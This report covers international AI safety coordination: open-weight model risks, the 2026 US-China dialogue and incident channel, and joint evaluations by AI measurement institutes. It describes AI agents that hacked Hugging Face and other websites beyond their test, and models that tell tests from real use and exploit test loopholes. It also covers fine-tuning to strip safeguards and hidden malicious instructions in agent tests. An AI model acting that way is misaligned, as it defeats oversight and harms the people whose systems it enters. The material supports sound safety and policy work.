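# International coordination on AI safety and the role of open-weight model developers

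## What would a shared risk assessment be, and why does it need open-weight developers?

International coordination on AI safety is the effort of governments, companies and scientists in different countries to agree on which AI systems are dangerous and what to do about them. One possible result is a shared risk assessment, a finding about the dangers of a particular model, or of AI generally, that two or more governments or developers accept as a basis for their decisions. The United States and China matter most because their companies make most of the strongest models. The United Arab Emirates has a smaller part, through state-backed laboratories that publish their own models.

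Most of the discussion concerns a few severe dangers. A model might help people with little training make biological or chemical weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule this out. There is more real-world evidence for the danger of cyberattacks, since security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations. Another danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it.

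### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The largest published models have nearly three trillion of them, as Gillin (2026) notes in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. The developer of a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests to a service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and methods, so outsiders can study how the developer made it.

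Fully open models are rare. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (Tech.eu, 2026) singles out this release as unusual. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. So "open-source AI" in the press nearly always means open weights.

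Licences also vary. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute its Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a firm that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Such a condition works on commercial companies but does very little to stop someone who wants to misuse the model in private.

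### What a developer gives up

Once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back, whereas it can still open a closed model later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the problem. This view has some credibility because the framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights.

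In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, because every existing copy would keep working even if OpenAI took the file down. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two.

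The developer also loses the ability to repair its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can filter requests and answers, and can change the filters whenever someone finds a way past them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse requests, which users can undo by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have so far done no better. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke state-of-the-art methods. If the developer publishes a corrected version, it helps only with users who choose to install it.

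Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer, because users then have less to restore. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). According to company figures reported by Metro Libre, the released model solves 81% of the problems in a hard security test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction. This is a real reduction, but the model still has most of the skill.

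Finally, a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer directly see what people do with the model. A company that runs a model as a service can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. A developer that has released the weights has indirect signs at best, such as modified copies posted on public sites.

How much this matters depends on the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what is already available. If the model only repeats what cheap tools already offer, that risk is small, even if the release is irreversible. The largest models also need expensive hardware and skilled staff to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But they note that one capable team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.

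They leave loss of control out of their framework because no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That is a defensible reading of the present evidence, and they say they will add the subject if the evidence changes. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, which would surely matter if one began to act outside its users' control.

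Under an international agreement, a worrying finding about a closed model would still be useful after launch, because the developer could act on it, but a finding about an open-weight model would have to arrive before publication, and the developer would have to be willing to wait for it. A government can't easily protect its own country by other means. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper pointed out in The Wire China in June 2026 that China blocks Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing models, yet 41% of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies. They also see an advantage in openness, because researchers in any country can examine the same weights without having to trust the developer or each other's governments.

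### Who publishes weights

China has the largest group of leading open-weight developers. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, published GLM-5.3 after a staged release that began in August. DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, has its V4 series, and the phone maker Xiaomi has MiMo-V2.6. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 Flash both appeared in the late-November user rankings summarised in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B in August, and it gathered likes faster than any earlier release on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). But Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed, and customers can reach it only through the vendor's service, according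 to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

American companies also commonly release some models openly and keep others closed. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 and Google has its Gemma 4 models, but both keep their flagships closed. Meta was for years the best-known American publisher of weights, through its Llama models. In the first seven months of 2026, however, American open-weight activity shifted towards chip companies, above all Nvidia and AMD, according to a Hugging Face study reported by 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Most of those months brought no original American open-weight model above 130 billion parameters. The two large exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion. Nvidia has since added Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, a speech-to-text model, and it bought Hugging Face in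 September. In December Amazon presented its first open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

Mistral, the main French developer, published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot's release, as PYMNTS noted in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. In the UAE, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, has published the Falcon models since 2023, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released K2 Think in September 2025.

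An agreement with "the open-weight developers" would therefore include companies that keep some products open and others closed, and that can switch a model between the two at will. It would also have to allow for newcomers, as Amazon's arrival suggests.

### Four degrees of agreement

When officials say that two countries agree about AI risk, they may mean anything from a shared vocabulary to a binding rule. It helps to distinguish four degrees of agreement.

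*Common terms* exist when the parties describe the same dangers in the same words. The *International AI Safety Report* is an example. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the UAE, nominated members to its advisory panel, though the published list has no nominee from the United States. The panel gave technical comments but endorsed no policy, so a government can accept every definition in the report without changing what it does.

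*Common test methods* go further, because the parties measure the danger in the same way. One such method is to fine-tune a model for misuse, as an attacker would, and then measure what it can do. OpenAI researchers did this with gpt-oss in biology and cyber security. In a test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Tse and colleagues now call for tests of this kind before any frontier open-weight release. An American company and a Chinese one thus favour much the same procedure, though no treaty requires it. Identical methods can still yield different scores, because scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability.

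With *accepted results*, one party relies on a finding that another party produced or that they produced together. For example, a Chinese regulator would be accepting a result if it treated a finding by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, as sufficient reason to ask DeepSeek for changes. CAISI has examined DeepSeek's models with American models as its benchmark, and a think tank close to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper describe these as parallel efforts.

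*Agreed consequences* set out in advance what happens after each assessment result. The Concordia and Z.AI framework includes a small version of this. Developers fully release models in the green zone, restrict or stage the release of those in the yellow zone, and suspend the release of those in the red zone until someone evaluates them again. Z.AI's handling of GLM-5.3 resembles the yellow case. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access, and it released the weights last. This account comes from Z.AI, in a document it helped write, and the zones are recommendations that nobody enforces. Two governments could still write the same rule into an agreement.

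Each degree usually builds on the one before, but a later one can exist without an earlier one. Washington and Beijing might agree that a developer must hold back any model that fails its own government's test, but never look at each other's results. They would then have an agreed consequence without an accepted result, and the agreement's value would depend on whether the two tests were equally strict.

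### Ten developers and one threshold

An illustrative calculation shows why the number of developers inside an agreement matters. Suppose ten developers publish weights, and each independently has a 5% chance in any year of publishing a model past some danger threshold. The chance that all ten stay below the threshold for a year is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one crosses it. Even one crossing matters because a single release makes the model permanently available to everyone.

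Now let some of the ten accept a rule against such releases and keep it without fail.

| Developers outside the rule | Chance of at least one crossing in a year | Over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40% | 92% |
| 5 | 23% | 72% |
| 1 | 5% | 23% |

If half of the developers join, the yearly risk falls by a little less than half. The first developer to join lowers it by about three percentage points and the last by five, more than any other. The five-year column shows how the risk accumulates even if no single year looks alarming.

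The 5% is invented, and the independence assumption is certainly wrong. Developers learn from the same papers and build on one another's models. According to a Hugging Face count reported by 华尔街见闻, most of the American open-weight models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. If a widely used base model crosses the threshold or has a flaw in its safeguards, the models built on it probably do too. In the extreme case, all ten developers would cross in the same years or not at all. The yearly chance of at least one crossing would then be 5% rather than 40%, but a partial agreement would not lower it, even if nine of the ten signed.

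The 5% is also unlikely to stay constant. The best open models match the scores of closed ones within months, so a threshold that looks remote this year may be routinely met next year. The agreement could also change the behaviour of developers who stay out. If five developers hold back their strongest models, the other five gain users and a reason to publish something stronger. If that raises their yearly chance of a dangerous release from 5% to 10% each, the risk of at least one such release is 41%, about the same as before anyone signed.

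## What have the United States and China agreed on AI risk so far?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had published matching statements on only three points of AI risk. In 2024, both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, both announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Officials and newspapers have described other points as agreed, including "minimum guardrails" and a principle on military AI, but these come from what Americans said in interviews. Either government can deny or reinterpret a spoken remark more easily than a statement both have published.

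### The talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and American and Chinese officials held the first talks devoted to the subject in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The delegations issued no joint statement. The White House said American officials had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round followed before Biden left office.

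Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary of the meeting included the same point. This probably required little concession from either government, since neither is known to want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. Neither promised to show the other how its nuclear command works, so each has to trust the other. Still, this is the only statement about a particular use of AI that appears in both governments' written accounts.

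### From Beijing to Washington

AI returned to the agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's 17 May fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation to Xi to visit Washington in the autumn. The public statement on AI came two days later from Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman. He said the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

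The timing of the dialogue was partly due to Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had released in April. Its ability to carry out cyberattacks raised concern among senior officials in both countries, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Even so, the two governments had announced few details of the dialogue by July. Later that month, Reuters reported that talks were planned for September, the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

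Those talks took place in New York on 20 September, alongside a trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covers AI in one sentence at the end, which reports only that the teams discussed it. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the American side had a proposal for an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

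Expectations for the summit were low. On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Xi, by contrast, said publicly that both countries had a responsibility to develop AI for good and keep it under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*.

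### Two texts and two names

The two governments published their results separately on 25 and 26 September. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today reprinted its points in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released a list of eight results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

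| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" | No mention |

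One government refers to a dialogue and the other to a channel, but their sentences are so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated them together before each government put in its own noun. This shared wording makes the commitment the most firmly established part of the 2026 record.

The evidence that the two countries agreed on a new name for AI is much weaker. According to the American text, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", but the text China's Foreign Ministry published the next day uses "AI" throughout. Trump's reason for the change is that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

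The choice of term matters because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system that exceeds humans in every field. If SI means all AI, as the administration uses it, the two channels cover the same incidents. Under the researchers' definition, an "SI incident" could not yet happen, because no such system exists. Nobody in either government has suggested reading the text that way, but a later official could use the ambiguity to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident. A definition would easily remove it.

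Neither the American fact sheet nor the Chinese text mentions open-weight models, testing or any duty on developers. Stan points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident, and the Chinese text does not either. CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but it cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing.

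### Why a channel seemed necessary

Two incidents in 2026 made a channel seem more urgent. Both involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers and the internet by themselves. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, a research organisation that investigated the case, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that OpenAI had also acknowledged that its agents hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal.

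Neither incident involved China, but the worry is what would happen if the next one did. The Straits Times article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. He called a hotline "a step in the right direction".

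LaRoche's argument is persuasive, but it assumes the government making the call knows what happened. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been a Chinese electricity company, Washington could have denied hostile intent during those nine days, but it could not have explained the attack. So a channel would need to be paired with rules that make developers notice such incidents and report them to their governments quickly.

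Open-weight models make this harder. OpenAI was running the agents itself and could examine its own records. If someone in a third country ran agents on a downloaded Chinese or American model, neither the developer nor its government would have records of the attack. That government could then say little more through the channel than that a company in its country had developed the model and that the government did not know who was using it. This might still calm a crisis if the other side believed it.

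It is also uncertain how the channel would work in practice. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what notice each side would give. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that the real questions were whether the text defined an incident and who would sit at each end, according to The Straits Times. He asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. (Proposals for such triggers belong to the comparison of possible agreements later on.)

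Who answers a call may matter as much as the definition. The two militaries had lines of communication in February 2023, but after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that month, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. The Chinese text of September 2026 separately records that the armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so the governments evidently see this weakness. Two months later, the AI channel was still not working, and the two governments had announced only that they intended to set it up.

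### Exchanging test practices

On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. He said the Americans expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, and warned against illusions about their differences.

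Bessent's statement is the closest any official statement has come to an agreement on method, but it is still some way from one. He described an expectation in prepared remarks to an American audience a week before a summit. China's September list includes nothing about testing. An exchange of practices would also not oblige either side to change its own.

Even so, the words "before their release" suit open-weight models, for which testing after release is too late. In practice, the two countries' leading developers release their models in different ways and so need different tests. An American laboratory preparing a closed model will want to know whether the filters around it hold, while a Chinese laboratory about to publish weights will find it more useful to test what the model does after someone has fine-tuned its refusals away. If officials exchange only the practices that their own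 companies use most, they may end up comparing results from tests that measure different things. They would do better to start with misuse fine-tuning, which OpenAI and Z.AI both already favour.

Cyber security would be an especially awkward subject. A good test of whether a model can break into a power grid's computers reveals a fair amount about how to do it, and the results show the other side where a country's defences are weak. Some supporters of dialogue see such insight as a benefit. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July that talks let Washington see China's successes and failures in AI. She asked how the United States could otherwise understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", Chow reported. Her argument is reasonable for Americans, but Chinese officials can read it too, which gives them a reason to send diplomats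 with little to say about technical matters.

The negotiators, Bessent and He Lifeng, are economic officials, and preparations for the next round are part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a November report from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. Such officials can trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs, which may be why the two sides have made any progress on AI. But they do not test models, and a useful exchange would need people who do, such as the staff of the American CAISI and their nearest Chinese equivalents.

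### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Relations had become tenser in the preceding days. On 13 November Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for more dialogue and cooperation on AI and opposed turning it into a security issue, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Three days later the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The same day, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about an AI supply chain agreement that Washington had signed with nine other countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles in the field, according to 曾 (2026), *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

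After the meeting, several outlets reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that comes from an interview Trump gave to the American broadcaster NBC. He said that he and Xi had talked about SI and thought it positive to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* gives this account, credited to Reuters, and Realitatea's is nearly identical. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes the interview slightly differently and reports it as an agreement to establish such guardrails.

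The phrase comes first-hand from Trump, who used it on television, but Xi's agreement remains unconfirmed. Trump's account calls for particular caution because he had also spoken for China in September, when he said that both countries wanted to leave matters as they were. He and Xi may have changed their minds since then, but it is at least as likely that Trump was describing a friendly conversation in which neither man proposed anything definite.

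The other reported result concerns military AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

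If Bessent's account is right, this goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which would leave out much of modern warfare. An air defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself would violate the first version but might be acceptable under the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he supported the principle, but warned that without clear limits on which decisions are left to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that China's armed forces want AI in order to speed up their decisions, which a human check would slow down.

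The only written text the leaders adopted in Shenzhen was a declaration with President Vladimir Putin of Russia. Realitatea lists its subjects as strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and United Nations reform, with no mention of AI.

### Global rules and exclusive circles

In his speech at the APEC summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He also called it "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that people had to watch, according to VOA. The speech came within a day of his remark about guardrails, but the two positions can be consistent. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States was committed to dialogue on super intelligence but would not let it "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. On this view, Washington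 can settle a few matters directly with Beijing, but no international body should have authority over American companies.

Xi used the same summit to call for an Asia-Pacific community of solidarity, openness and inclusive development, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The American press contrasted his remarks with Trump's, but the passage concerns regional cooperation in general and does not mention AI. China's objection to the American approach is clearer in Mao's reply about exclusive circles. Beijing wants arrangements that are open to many countries and dislikes groups of American allies, while Washington takes nearly the opposite position. The bilateral dialogue may be acceptable to both because it is neither a global institution nor a bloc, but this also means that a finding reached there would not automatically count for anyone else, including the UAE.

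It is uncertain how long the United States will remain willing to hold talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve such talks. He thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right about the effect of Trump's confidence, strong Chinese releases could make talks harder to approve even as they increase the need for them. Bessent has told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He did not propose assessing those models jointly.

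### Whether the dialogue met in November

聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had formally confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round, and that officials had been working out the agenda, participants and topics in person and online. This report is the only source for the date. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day, who attended or what was on the agenda, so it is not known whether anyone raised open-weight models.

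Even the numbering of the rounds is unclear. 聯合新聞網 counts the New York talks of September as the first, and both governments' texts refer to a "next exchange", which implies an earlier one. But when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend, Mao did not say that it had already met. She referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so a government that wanted to claim it had kept the November deadline could point to the leaders' own conversation, even if no specialists had met.

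### How far the agreement reaches

The United States and China have reached only part of the first of the four degrees of agreement. Both refer to risks, benefits, incidents and human control, but they disagree in print about what to call the technology. They have not defined an incident or published a joint list of the dangers that concern them. The *International AI Safety Report*, to which China contributed a panel member, is far more detailed than anything the two governments have written together.

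Bessent expects common test methods, but there is no matching Chinese text. Neither government has said it would accept the other's test results, and they have not agreed on what should happen when a model turns out to be dangerous.

The incident channel is a small exception to this order. It amounts to an agreed consequence that requires no shared tests, because each government is supposed to inform the other of serious incidents, but each decides for itself what is serious. Such a channel can limit the damage from a model already in use. For an open-weight model, the decision that matters comes earlier, when the developer chooses whether to publish it, and nothing in the record so far would lead either government to inform the other at that point.

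Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so any further step there would probably again be bilateral.

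## Which international bodies already assess AI risk together?

No international body is known to have tested an AI model with both the United States and China taking part. The bodies that include China summarise research or hold discussions, and the one network that runs joint tests does not include China.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the most detailed shared account of AI risk. Governments asked for it at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led both editions. More than 30 people wrote the February 2026 edition. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a fuller draft went to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Bengio and his colleagues had full discretion over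 the text and adopted the comments they thought appropriate.

Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown later. The AI report didn't need this approval, so no government could weaken its findings, but none has to endorse them either.

China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the panel, and the UAE nominated Noora AlMalek, who works in its government office for AI. In July 2025, the UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* still listed an American member, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. Bengio later confirmed that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition, although it had backed the previous one. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped write the 2026 report.

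Chinese scientists' involvement went beyond a single panel seat. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group. The industry reviewers included Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Emirati technology group G42, but none of the Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI. The companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models therefore had no formal say in the best shared description of the risks.

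Open-weight models have their own section in the chapter on risk management, next to technical safeguards, and are not listed as a risk. This makes sense because open release mainly changes how well anyone can control dangers that exist anyway. In a foreword, India's technology minister calls "responsible openness" of models essential for poorer countries.

It found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This complicates any plan to exchange test results, because two governments could both wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

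Officials seem to use the report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July meeting of policy experts at which participants said that the report's main categories (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. It also describes California's rules on reporting AI incidents as drawing partly on the report. These remarks are anonymous and second-hand, but if they are right, the report has influenced rules in both China and the United States, even though the US federal government no longer supports it.

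### The testing institutes

Nine countries and the European Union run a network of AI safety and security institutes. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and the UAE are not members.

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the British technology ministry (DSIT). The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The network's new name is clumsy but accurate, because the members study how to measure models and do not decide which ones are safe.

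They have published three joint tests. For the pilot in autumn 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff all examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used public tests of ordinary skills, including school mathematics and reading comprehension, because they wanted to find out whether three institutes would get the same answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

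| Institute | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The original gap of 6.5 points in mathematics arose because the institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and had extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. They found this only after sharing their code and reading the transcripts together.

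The gap in reading comprehension scores has a different cause. None of the teams made a mistake, but the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. The test's F1 score combines how much of the model's answer was correct with how much of the correct answer it gave. If an agreement had set a limit of 80 on this score, the model would have crossed it in the American team's test but not in the British or Singaporean team's.

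When a model is tested for a dangerous skill, the highest score is usually the most informative, since a determined attacker will also spend time working on the instructions given to the model. But a developer whose model failed could reply that the foreign testers had tried harder than anyone else. An agreement would need to set both the test and the amount of effort in advance.

### Languages and agents

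The second test, published in February 2025, used two more open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, to check whether safeguards that work in English also work in nine other languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered crime, privacy and intellectual property or tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English but stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. In several languages, including Mandarin, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

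A separate part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on cyber security with more than 130,000 prompts. The British institute ran these tests, and the Americans contributed to the analysis, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This time the members agreed on their prompting beforehand, which saved much of the work of reconciling results.

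The third test, released in July 2025, dealt with agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, which covered nine languages and compared a large closed model with a smaller open-weight one. Agents received tasks such as finding a fake passport, or harmless tasks with a malicious instruction hidden in a file. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the closed model passed about 46% of the time on average and the open one about 23%.

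These figures don't measure only unsafe behavior, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using its tools incorrectly. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in such technical failures. An agent that uses its tools badly can therefore look unsafe, and it might become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. The two models also differed in size, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of openness.

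Grading was another source of disagreement. The institutes used two language models as automatic judges and compared their grades with those of human graders. One judge's grades differed from the human grades on 15 to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23 to 41%, depending on the language. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both were stricter. If Chinese and American testers relied on automatic judges, they might find a difference between two models that came entirely from the grading.

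The British, European and Australian institutes ran the cyber security part on two open-weight models, changing one setting at a time to see what affected the score. Most changes made little difference, but the choice of test mattered a lot. Both models did far worse on a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks than on an easier set of 79.

Repeated attempts also mattered. On the easier set, one model had mixed results on 57% of the tasks, solving each in some attempts and failing it in others. If a model solves a task in 20% of its attempts, its average score is 20%, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Both figures are accurate, though the second is closer to the real danger if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, as anyone running an open-weight model at home can.

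### Who controls the joint tests

Members of a joint test rarely share all of the work. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each member's role and found that the institutes leading an exercise always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on phishing and impersonation for the third test, in which Kiswahili was among the languages where the automatic judges were least reliable. There is no record of Kenya running a model, or of Canada, a much richer country, doing so. The records do not show whether the two countries chose this role.

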